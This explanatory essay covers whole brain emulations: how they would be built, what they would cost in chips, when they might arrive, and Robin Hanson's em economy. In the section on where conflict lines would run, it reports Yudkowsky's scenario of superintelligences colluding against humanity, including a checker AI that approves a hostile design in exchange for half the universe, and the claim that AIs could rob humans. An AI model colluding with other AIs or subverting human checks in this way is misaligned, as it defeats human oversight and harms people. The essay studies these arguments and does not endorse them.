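# Whole Brain Emulations as a Third Party Between Biological Humans and AIs

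## What is a brain emulation, and why might emulations form a third party?

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. To make one, researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and the connections between them, and run the model. If the model were accurate enough, it would remember, think and act as that person did. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Writers also call emulations "uploads" or, following the economist Robin Hanson, "ems".

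Emulations would share some traits with biological humans, whose minds run on living brains, and some with AIs, meaning machine minds that engineers design or train rather than copy from a particular brain. An emulation would need chips and electricity, as an AI does, but it would also remember a human childhood. If biological humans and AIs fell into conflict, it is not obvious which side emulations would support, if either.

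### From a brain to a running model

The usual definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by the Oxford philosophers Sandberg and Bostrom. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where it means running one machine's low-level operations on another, as when a laptop runs an old console's games. An emulation has to match the internal steps that cause a system's outward results, while a simulation only has to match the results.

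They give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs, with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here f is the rule that moves the state forward and g is the rule that turns the state into behaviour. A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. A model of a brain probably cannot meet this strict test. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error at the start can grow until the two systems behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the person might well have done, though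 perhaps not exactly what they would have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes three kinds of work needed to make an emulation. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace which neurons connect to which. Then they build a model from that wiring map, tune it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and connect it to a real or virtual body. The slicing destroys the brain, so an emulation made this way would exist only after the original person had died.

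Complete wiring maps exist only for very small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Models of the worm reproduce some of its basic behaviour. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the same resolution is about one cubic millimetre. Researchers have identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and fully checked 104 of them. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

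Emulating a brain doesn't require knowing why it is intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes would be enough. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared the process to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding what the program does. An emulation would therefore inherit its motives, including its loyalties, from the original person rather than have them chosen by its makers.

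### How an emulation differs from an AI

AI developers start with a network whose connection strengths, or weights, are random numbers. They adjust the weights using an enormous amount of text and practice tasks until the network's answers score well. For an emulation, the equivalent of the weights would come from measuring a brain. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* draws this parallel and adds that a scan is useless unless researchers also know the rules by which neurons compute and by which their connections change over hours and days.

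Those slower rules matter because a brain keeps learning while it is in use, whereas today's AIs are trained first and can still be useful with fixed weights. Most emulation demonstrations so far have left out learning. According to the memo, a human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could not form new memories, so it could not keep a promise or hold a grudge. The question of whose side emulations would take therefore applies only to emulations that can learn.

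An AI can imitate a particular person without being an emulation of them. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. An emulation would recall the event or report that it could not. Roger Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* (2023), an essay on the ethics of the technology, uses a broader definition that also counts a sufficiently accurate statistical copy of a person as an emulation, perhaps one that runs on the same kind of network as today's chatbots. The stricter definition is safer for predicting loyalties, because a conflict between biological humans and AIs would be an unfamiliar situation, in which an imitation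 might stop resembling the person it was based on.

Whether an emulation would feel anything is a separate dispute. Hanson argued in 1994 that an emulation must at least act as if it feels, since it acts like the original, and that many people would therefore believe it does. An emulation could bargain, vote or rebel whether or not it feels anything.

### What emulations share with each side

| | Biological human | Emulation | AI |
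|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Food, air, a living body | Chips, power, cooling | Chips, power, cooling |
| Copying and backup | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Speed of thought | Fixed by biology | Adjustable | Adjustable |
| Editing and deletion | Drugs, surgery, death | Open to whoever controls the hardware | Open to whoever controls the hardware |
| Memories | A human life | The same human life, up to the scan | No human life |
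| Motives | Evolution and upbringing | The original's, at least at first | Training or design |
| Relatives | Yes | The original's | None |
| Language | Learned in childhood | Learned in childhood | Learned in training |
| Citizenship | Usually holds one | Held one before the scan | Never held one |

An emulation resembles AIs because it runs on a computer, and that remains true for as long as it exists. Most of its resemblances to biological humans come from its past human life, which grows more distant with time. Relatives die, and the law may no longer recognise a former citizen. Shared language is the weakest of these resemblances, since AIs now speak human languages fluently. Shared motives are the strongest, but the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours doubts, in *Whole brain emulation*, that human motives would survive in such an alien digital environment.

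Because emulations can be edited and copied, they have a fear that few biological humans have reason to share. Hanson pointed out that thieves who stole a single copy of an emulation might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves in hidden places. He expected some emulations to want physical skulls that destroy their contents when anyone breaks in. An AI that cared about its own future would have much the same worry.

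### The dispute over where the line would run

The question matters more because people disagree about what the other two parties would do. Some writers on AI risk expect separate AIs to join forces against humanity even if the AIs want quite different things. In the essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person) with twenty different goals. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because they can reason reliably about each other's code and humans can't. In his illustration, an AI that wants only staples designs some nanotechnology, and people have another AI, which wants only paperclips, check the design. The designer commits to share half the universe with the checker if it approves the design. The checker can verify this commitment, so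 it approves the design.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case. It suggests that AIs could cooperate by inspecting each other's minds, or by together building a new AI that they all trust. It also argues that an AI could rob humans without losing its reputation among other AIs, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without looking like a thief to the neighbours.

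Others deny that "human versus AI" would be the main line of conflict. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, asks why the world would split that way rather than into mixed coalitions of humans and AIs, or several rival coalitions of AIs. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AIs with property would hesitate to rob anyone for fear of being robbed next. Hanson, too, is quoted in a 2022 online discussion, *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, calling it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system. A participant there replied that European powers divided up Africa even though they constantly fought each other.

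Emulations fit neither picture well. In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that AIs differ from humans because engineers can log what they learn from, look at all their neurons and perhaps upgrade them. Assadi asked whether he would count a digital emulation of a human as a human, and Filan said he would. Assadi then observed that an emulation ought to have much the same possibilities as an AI. Filan therefore counts as human a being with the same features he had used to distinguish AIs from humans.

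Yudkowsky's test gives a lopsided result for emulations. An emulation is software, so a superintelligence might learn to read it. But the emulation would have a human intellect, and would be no better at reading the superintelligence than the person it was copied from. It might therefore be unable to check any promises the AIs made to it.

Emulations would not necessarily act as a bloc. Dearnaley says they would be no more aligned with each other than people are, and Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. "Third party" refers to their position between humans and AIs, whether or not they agree among themselves.

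### Three meanings of "siding with"

The phrase "siding with" can mean three things. Two parties have the same interests when the same events leave both better off or both worse off. They have the same values when they want the same outcomes, including ones that don't benefit them. They act together when they pool their efforts against someone else in a conflict.

The second of these is ambiguous, because having human values can mean wanting things like food, safety and admiration for oneself, or wanting other people to have them. Having human desires in the first sense doesn't put an emulation on humanity's side, though Dearnaley complains that some readers assume it must. Stalin had such desires, and two people with identical selfish desires are rivals. An emulation shares values with biological humans in the relevant sense only if it cares what happens to them.

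Suppose a city runs short of electricity one winter and the council must cut power either to its data centres or to several thousand homes. One data centre runs an emulation of a lawyer whose daughter lives in one of the homes. A power cut would stop the lawyer's mind until spring, as it would the AIs in the same building, so she shares their interest in keeping the data centres running. But her values differ from theirs. She wants her daughter and the neighbours to stay warm, while the AIs in this example care only about finishing their contracts.

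With the same interests and values, she might speak for the householders and accept being switched off, or she might join the AIs in a lawsuit to keep the data centres running if they agree to pay for generators in her daughter's street. Her choice depends on what the AIs offer, whether she can trust them to deliver it, and what the householders would do for her in return.

### Where the question came from

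The idea of copying a brain into a computer is older than the question of whether the copy would side with humans or AIs. Hanson's essay in the magazine *Extropy* cites a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle of Xerox PARC, on whether large-scale analysis of brain tissue was feasible, and Charles Platt's 1991 novel *The Silicon Man*. Hanson added an account of the society that would follow if emulations arrived before human-level AI. He thought designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face, so computers could match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to match its abilities. Copying a brain would then be the quicker way to get those abilities. He based this view on nine years in AI research and noted that many of his colleagues disagreed.

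Under that condition there are only two parties, emulations and ordinary people. Hanson expected cheap copying to bring a population explosion and falling wages, and he foresaw a political reaction against "machine-people". He answered the fear that emulations might seize power by pointing out that short people could try to kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He advised integrating emulations into society as fully as possible, since sharply segregated groups are the ones that revolt. A footnote extends the argument to any AIs capable of wanting to revolt. Otherwise AI appears mainly at the end of his scenario, when competitively priced human-level AI might end the era of emulations.

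Since then, researchers have done more on the engineering than on the politics. The Oxford workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which both Hanson and Merkle attended, set aside social and economic effects. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out ethical and social questions.

Hanson's condition now looks unlikely. The 2026 memo finds almost no overlap between the dates experts give for human emulation and for AI of general human ability, and it forecasts that emulations will follow such AI by at least a year, and probably by several. If so, there will be three parties from the day the first emulation runs. Biological humans and AIs will already have dealt with each other, and one or both will have decided that emulations were worth making.

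## When could emulations exist, and how many could run beside AIs?

The delay between AI and the first human emulation would depend mostly on how hard it is to scan a brain and to learn the rules by which its cells compute and change. A scan has to capture which neurons connect, how strongly, and through what kind of synapse (a junction where one neuron passes signals to another). The April 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning and learning the rules as largely separate problems. Each person would need a new scan, but researchers could probably learn the rules once and reuse them, because people differ mostly in their wiring.

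### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, a record of the wiring would take up about two petabytes, which would fit on a hundred large hard disks. Extracting the wiring is harder than storing it, because the images must show details about 15 nanometres across, and a full set would take up about 10²¹ bytes.

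Electron microscopes can resolve that much detail, but they are slow. By the memo's estimate, scanning a human brain with them would take 190,000 machine-years and cost around $100 billion. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue 16 to 24 times in a gel so that light microscopes can resolve synapses. If engineers can pair it with the fastest light microscopes, which don't yet work at the necessary resolution, the scan would take about 16,000 machine-years and cost perhaps $4 billion.

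Software then has to trace each neuron through the images. In the cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers have imaged, experts spent over three and a half hours correcting the software's tracing of each neuron they checked. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. But Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, cuts human checking about eightyfold.

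Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds. They know less about how synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and less still about how the brain grows and prunes connections over days and weeks. Slower changes are harder to study because seeing how a synapse changes would require imaging it in full detail more than once, and the methods that give full detail destroy the tissue.

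One way around this is to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at set times and record the state of their molecules. The memo prices a million such measurements at about $100 million and a hundred million at $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many it would take. Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse. This currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, but clever AIs would have more room to improve the method.

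### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped the wiring of about ten worms. According to Schons, the best recordings of their neural activity cover only about half the neurons in a worm that is held still, and less than a third in one that can crawl, because its head moves too fast for the software to follow. The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, can crawl but can't learn. Zanichelli and colleagues found no species in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The larval zebrafish comes closest, at about 80%.

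Fruit fly research has produced the most news. In 2024 a group at UC Berkeley built a model from the wiring of all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain and fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, although the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a similar model to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that this simulated fly cannot form a memory.

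In September, the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The map holds about 166,700 neurons and is free to use. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists some of the hobbyist projects that used it, including playing Doom and trading Bitcoin. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code behind several of these projects and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of them don't run the full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on one song and could not play others.

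Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that an emulation is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached the wiring of a worm to a simulated fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network had supplied the skill. The researchers call the result biologically meaningless. Fluent conversation likewise wouldn't prove that a human emulation worked as the person's brain had.

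Mouse emulations are much further off. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 of them. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health hopes to have the infrastructure for mapping a complete mouse brain by 2033.

In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 chips. The model was a test of computing, not a copy of anyone's brain. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons, and gave each neuron only a fraction of its normal number of synapses. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th the speed of a real brain.

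### Why memory decides the number of chips

The memo bases its hardware estimate on one of the more detailed models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. The model runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so a simple program would update every synapse 10,000 times per second. That takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or some 200,000 H100-equivalents (one is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip). Fetching every synapse from memory that often would slow the chips down, so the program would actually need 400,000 to a million.

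Most of this work is unnecessary because a neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times per second, so no signal arrives at a given synapse in over 99.9% of steps. A better program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating all the changes since the last signal at once. Together with lower-precision numbers, this reduces the arithmetic to about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, even though the memo includes slow learning rules that most earlier estimates leave out.

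The computer still has to store every synapse, however, including the idle ones. At about 20 bytes each they fill some 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Two divisions then show what an emulation needs:

chips to hold the synapses = 3.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes per chip ≈ 44,000

chips to do the arithmetic = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second ÷ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per chip ≈ 4,600

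The larger number sets the chip count, so about nine-tenths of the chips are there for their memory. To get below 40,000, engineers would have to delete the weakest synapses. The memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips assumes they can delete a substantial share of these synapses, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model.

| | No synapses deleted | Some deleted (central estimate) | Most deleted |
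|---|---|---|---|
| Memory needed | 3.5 petabytes | 2 petabytes | 1 petabyte |
| Chips to do the arithmetic | about 8,000 | about 5,000 | about 2,300 |
| Chips to hold the synapses | about 40,000 | about 20,000 | about 10,000 |
| Cost per hour, at $2 per chip | $80,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Emulations on all AI chips of 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The bottom row uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. One percent of them could run either about 20 emulations or thousands to tens of thousands of copies of an AI. The forecast for the end of 2027 is 100 million H100-equivalents, which could run 5,000 emulations if all of them were used, or 50 if 1% were. A million emulations would need 20 billion H100-equivalents, 500 times the forecast for 2026.

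At $40,000 an hour, one emulation costs about $350 million a year to run, which will matter a lot once emulations compete with AIs for hardware. Chips with more memory would help more than chips that calculate faster. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 7,000 of them could store the two petabytes in the central estimate.

### Why emulations couldn't run very fast

Speed has a separate limit because a neuron's next state depends on signals from neurons on other chips. All 20,000 chips have to finish one step and exchange results before any can begin the next. Each step covers 0.1 milliseconds (100 microseconds) of brain time, so to run at N times human speed, the whole system must complete each step in 100/N microseconds.

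With 86 billion neurons spread over 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for communication. At ten times, the limit is ten microseconds, which is too short even for the update. Adding chips would give each one fewer neurons but raise the cost of an already very expensive emulation. At a hundred times human speed, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network.

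The memo therefore puts the practical limit at about five times human speed. An emulation running that fast would experience five years in each calendar year, and each hour it experienced would cost about $8,000.

### When the first one might run

Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human emulation will run by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. That assumes researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, and then with a mouse's in the 2030s. The cost could be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that human emulation will eventually happen, likely a few decades from now. Saad (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, writes that detailed emulations may not be feasible for decades.

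Even the late-2040s date is for a generic model rather than a copy of one person, because Schons expects the first models to combine data from many brains. According to the memo, the forecast also seems to assume an emulation that can't learn. A generic model would have no relatives to protect and no former citizenship to reclaim, so most of the reasons for expecting an emulation to side with biological humans wouldn't apply to it.

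Very capable AI would shorten the schedule, but the work would still take months. Even if AIs could do all the thinking, including tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing the simulation, learning the rules would take 3 to 12 months by the memo's estimate, because each batch of neurons in a dish needs one to three months to mature. Scanning and testing a mouse would take another two to four months, and the human scan two to four more. These steps mostly have to happen in sequence. If everything worked the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment, the first emulation might run after about six months. The memo's more realistic estimate is over a year.

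As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Brain emulation has so far produced an emulated fly that can't remember anything. The memo expects AI of general human ability within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which leaves little time for emulations to come first. AI will certainly speed up parts of the work on emulations, but Schons doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

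Hanson has long expected the opposite order. In an interview for Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said that emulations require cheap computers, detailed enough scans, and models of every type of brain cell, and that all three would probably arrive within roughly a century. In the talk *What if Cheap Emulations?*, Hanson (2023) still suggested that the age of emulations could begin in the next century. A year later he believed that emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap human-level AI, according to the online explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

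Hanson's claim could still hold because it specifies "cheap" AI, and an AI might prove theorems long before it could replace people in nearly every job at a lower price. But emulations have to become cheap too. At $8,000 per subjective hour, they cost 40 times as much as a senior professional paid $200 an hour. Hanson's order would require AI to stall for decades while the cost of emulation fell at least fortyfold, and AI's progress since 2024 makes such a stall hard to believe.

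### Would brain research speed up AI first?

Research on emulation might make AI arrive sooner. Long before a team could emulate a whole person, it could run smaller models, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron learns, a patch of cortex, or an entire mouse brain. An AI company could enlarge the patch of cortex and train it on useful tasks, without needing the rest of the brain or caring whether the result was still human. The explainer on arrival order makes a related argument, that modelling the brain's components would probably teach engineers to build brain-like AI before anyone could copy a brain exactly.

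Some people who worry about AI risk therefore oppose emulation research. In their view, it does harm at every stage until a complete and faithful emulation of a human runs, and few projects would get that far. They also expect researchers to fill gaps in their measurements with machine learning, adjusting the model until it performs well. It is easier to train a system to be competent than to be human, so each gap filled this way would tend to make the emulation more capable without making it more like a person. It might match the original for 30 seconds and then diverge as its artificial learning rules changed it.

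The history of AI suggests that brain research speeds it up only slightly. The memo sorts the main advances in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them, and finds a strong influence on only two, the original idea of an artificial neural network and a 1989 design later used to recognise images. Brain research had no influence on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The memo concludes that neuroscience speeds up AI by perhaps 3%, and that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

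Opponents can answer that this history is a poor guide to what a nearly successful project would reveal, because nobody was close to emulating anything at the time. The memo partly allows for this by supposing a 20% chance per decade that brain research uncovers a principle AI developers have missed, which would save them five years. On average, that saves one year per decade, a 10% speed-up. The memo describes even this estimate as generous.

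Defenders of brain mapping argue that a wiring map mostly records what one brain has already learned, and that AI developers would gain far more from knowing how brains work out something new. Researchers have already published much about the circuits involved in that, based on smaller studies. Defenders add that a complete map might help make AIs safer by showing which cells produce innate drives such as compassion. Opponents reply that anyone trying to build a dangerous partial emulation could use a published map too.

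A project could try to avoid the problem by leaving out the learning rules, but an emulation without memory would not serve the project's purpose. It could also keep its results secret, but a large staff would have to stay silent for many years.

Some defenders add that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. That is a good answer while the companies are free to continue. If governments halted AI development, brain laboratories might become the main source of new methods, and people would also have the most reason to fund emulation.

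### Which versions of the question remain

In the most likely scenario, emulations arrive late and in small numbers, among AIs that can already do almost any intellectual work better than they can. AIs would have done most of the engineering, so whoever controlled those AIs would probably choose whose brain to scan. There might be a few dozen emulations, each depending on someone to pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year for its hardware.

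Emulations would matter more if they arrived during a halt in AI development, which is their best chance according to the memo. The memo puts the chance that emulations of trusted people would be useful for safety at all at 10%, and the chance that world politics would then permit a halt at 10%, or 1% for both. The halt would also have to last long enough. If its monthly risk of collapse is a constant h, its chance of lasting T months is e^(−hT). A halt that lasts five years on average would have about an 82% chance of surviving the 12 months needed to build an emulation.

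However, the 12-month timetable assumes that AIs can do nearly all the thinking. If governments stopped AI development before that point, the timetable would be closer to Schons's 20 years or more. That halt would have only about a 2% chance of lasting 20 years. A very long halt is the only plausible way for emulations to arrive before AIs of general human ability.

Emulations that need much less computation would let more of them run, but would not make the first one possible sooner. Engineers might train a small neural network to imitate a full emulation, a process called distillation. The memo cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to do the brain's thinking. About eight H100s can perform that many operations, and if memory were not a limit, the chips of 2026 could run about five million such minds.

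It's unclear whether a compressed copy would still be the same person. The memo's guess is that imitating someone's next few seconds would take fairly little compute. To learn how their beliefs change over the years, the small network might first need a record of the full emulation living through those years. If so, a large population of compressed emulations would have to wait for a few full ones, which need more compute, while AIs kept improving.

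## What does Robin Hanson's em economy predict?

Hanson's forecast assumes emulations far cheaper to run than today's chips would allow. In a 1994 essay and then in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he asked what would happen if running an emulation cost less than an ordinary wage. He concluded that emulations would take nearly all the jobs and earn little more than it cost to run them.

### Why wages would fall to the price of hardware

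Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her belongings, while the copy would start with only her memories and skills. Hanson assumes she doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She would then agree to be copied if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on what it could earn.

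Let w be the yearly wage, h the yearly cost of hardware, power and cooling, and m the least she would want to have left over. She agrees to a copy whenever

w > h + m.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose clients spend $10 billion a year on contract lawyers, whatever lawyers charge, and 100,000 lawyers share it equally, so each earns $100,000. An emulation costs $20,000 a year to run, and this lawyer will agree to be copied if a copy earns at least $5,000 a year more than that. A copy would have $80,000 left after paying for its hardware, so she agrees. The copy needs no childhood or law school and can start work at once. A second copy is worth making for the same reason, and so is a third, but every new lawyer reduces what the others earn.

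| Contract lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Who drops out at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | Nobody |
| 250,000 | $40,000 | Biological lawyers, who need $40,000 for food and housing |
| 400,000 | $25,000 | The first lawyer's copies, who want $5,000 beyond running costs |
| 476,000 | $21,000 | A second lawyer's copies, who want only $1,000 beyond running costs |

The wage keeps falling until even the least demanding emulations stop making copies. Hanson's argument requires only a few people who reason this way, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. In the end there are almost five times as many contract lawyers as before, and nearly all of them are copies of one person. The lawyers spend about 95% of what clients pay them on hardware, power and cooling, so most of the money goes to whoever owns the chips and power stations.

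A copy wouldn't need savings, because a lender could buy its hardware and take repayment out of its wages. To discourage deliberate default, lenders might refuse any emulation whose fellow copies had done it. Emulations could also enter professions that none of them had trained for. If the pay were good enough, investors would fund one emulation's training and then copy the trained version.

Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. A million copies of one mind might also do badly at work that needs fresh ideas. Hanson expected almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people had been scanned and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He calls this a subsistence wage. Emulations earning it wouldn't go hungry or get ill, because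 they could live in comfortable virtual surroundings, but they might work 12 hours of every subjective day.

### Cities, clans and growth

Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few very dense cities. He thinks they would typically run at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, two emulations would notice a delay in conversation if their hardware were more than 15 kilometres apart. Cooling pipes would fill about half of a city's volume and might carry out water close to boiling. His chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) describes these cities as likely toxic to biological humans, who would control most of the rest of the Earth. This separation fits badly with his advice to integrate emulations into society.

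Emulations would also have few family ties to biological humans. Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Each clan would borrow, bargain and take part in politics as a unit, and large clans would discriminate against small ones. Any living biological relatives of a typical emulation would therefore come from one of about a thousand families, and most biological humans would have no relatives in the dominant clans.

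The em economy would also grow extremely fast. In a standard model, output is a product of powers of capital and labour, for example

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where K is machines and buildings and L is workers. If factories double K while L stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because there aren't enough people to use the new machines. Once a factory can make the hardware for new workers as well, K and L can double together, and output doubles.

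Hanson uses two methods to estimate how fast an em economy would grow. The first is based on factories, which today take about one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to the ones they contain. The second is based on history. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he gives the doubling time of the human economy as roughly 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Another jump of similar size would mean doubling about once a month, the figure he uses throughout the book. At that rate, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

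Biological humans couldn't earn wages in this economy, but they would start out owning everything it grew from, including land, shares and patents. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson predicts that all humans would have to retire quickly, though collectively they would be rich and getting richer. If total wealth doubled every month for a year while humans' share of it fell from 100% to 1%, they would still end up about 40 times as rich as before, provided emulations respected their property. Hanson hopes emulations would do so for the same reasons people today respect the property of retirees.

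### What about people who own nothing?

A large total doesn't help people who have no share in it. Hanson accepts this in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he points out that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages. He writes that without charity or insurance, "they might starve."

Hanson proposes a form of insurance that needs no insurance company. He would define the disaster precisely, for instance as a fall in the share of people in the labour force from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, and then split each unit of a broad fund of shares, bonds and property into two tickets. One ticket becomes the whole unit if the disaster happens before a set date, and the other becomes the whole unit if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay out, so their prices must add up to the price of the unit. Workers buy the first ticket and investors buy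 the second. If the yearly risk is 1%, insuring a wage of $30,000 costs about $300 a year.

The plan works only for people who buy early. At a 10% yearly risk, the same cover would cost about $3,000, more than many workers earning $30,000 could afford. Hanson suggests that technology companies could buy tickets for their employees, and cities for their residents. People with neither an employer nor a functioning local government would still have no cover. In 1994 he recommended letting people swap part of their future wages for shares in investment funds, but those wages lose their value as soon as investors expect emulations to arrive.

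Very few biological humans who own nothing could support themselves by becoming emulations. Investors would choose people at the peak of successful careers for the first scans. A person with ordinary skills would have little chance of founding one of the thousand clans, and an emulation without paid work couldn't pay for its own hardware. Those who remained biological and owned nothing would therefore depend on gifts or taxes, whether emulations or AIs had replaced them as workers.

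### Which assumptions have failed?

Hanson assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so for a long period employers would have no better substitute for a human mind than an emulation. He based this on informal conversations with AI researchers, who told him their own fields had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take centuries.

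The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that Hanson had set aside surveys in which hundreds of AI researchers gave much earlier dates for AI. For emulation, Hanson had relied on a few enthusiasts and hadn't asked any neuroscientists. Alexander was right that AI would come before emulation. AI is already well past the halfway mark, and as Belkin writes in *Lena, or the road not taken*, machine learning, not brain measurement, has produced digital intelligence.

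In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised his estimate of the chance that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide to 80%, up from at least 5%. He argued that the book would still apply if emulations, competing with other software, earned only a tenth of world income. But he assumed that no research team would suddenly invent general AI, and that emulations would win back jobs from computers because they would be much cheaper than biological workers. The likely cost of running emulations makes the second assumption implausible for a long time.

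A second assumption is that emulations can't be redesigned much, because Hanson thinks the brain is so complicated that engineers will manage only modest adjustments. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) describes these as at most a doubling of IQ. The review considers the difficulty of understanding human-level intelligence the most doubtful part of the scenario. Alexander expects even simple changes could go far, because employers could test them on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong. Nobody can test this yet, because no emulation exists. However, Hanson pictured researchers of ordinary human ability doing the redesigning, and advanced AIs would now probably do it instead.

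He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and running costs that rise in proportion to speed up to about a million times the human rate. The 2026 memo's limit of about five times human speed on ordinary AI chips contradicts the assumption about speed. Such a limit would make em society far less strange, but it wouldn't protect wages. Hanson says that fast thinking adds little to economic growth compared with the ability to manufacture workers.

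The wage argument also holds if the first assumption fails, because the inequality w > h + m applies to any worker that can be copied, whether or not it is an emulation. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* applies similar reasoning to machines in general. At first, machines do only a few jobs and make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise. Later, they can do most jobs, and wages can fall. If AIs reach that point before emulations exist, biological humans will have lost their wages to AIs, and the first emulations will enter a labour market where wages are already low.

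### Caplan's complaint about the missing humans

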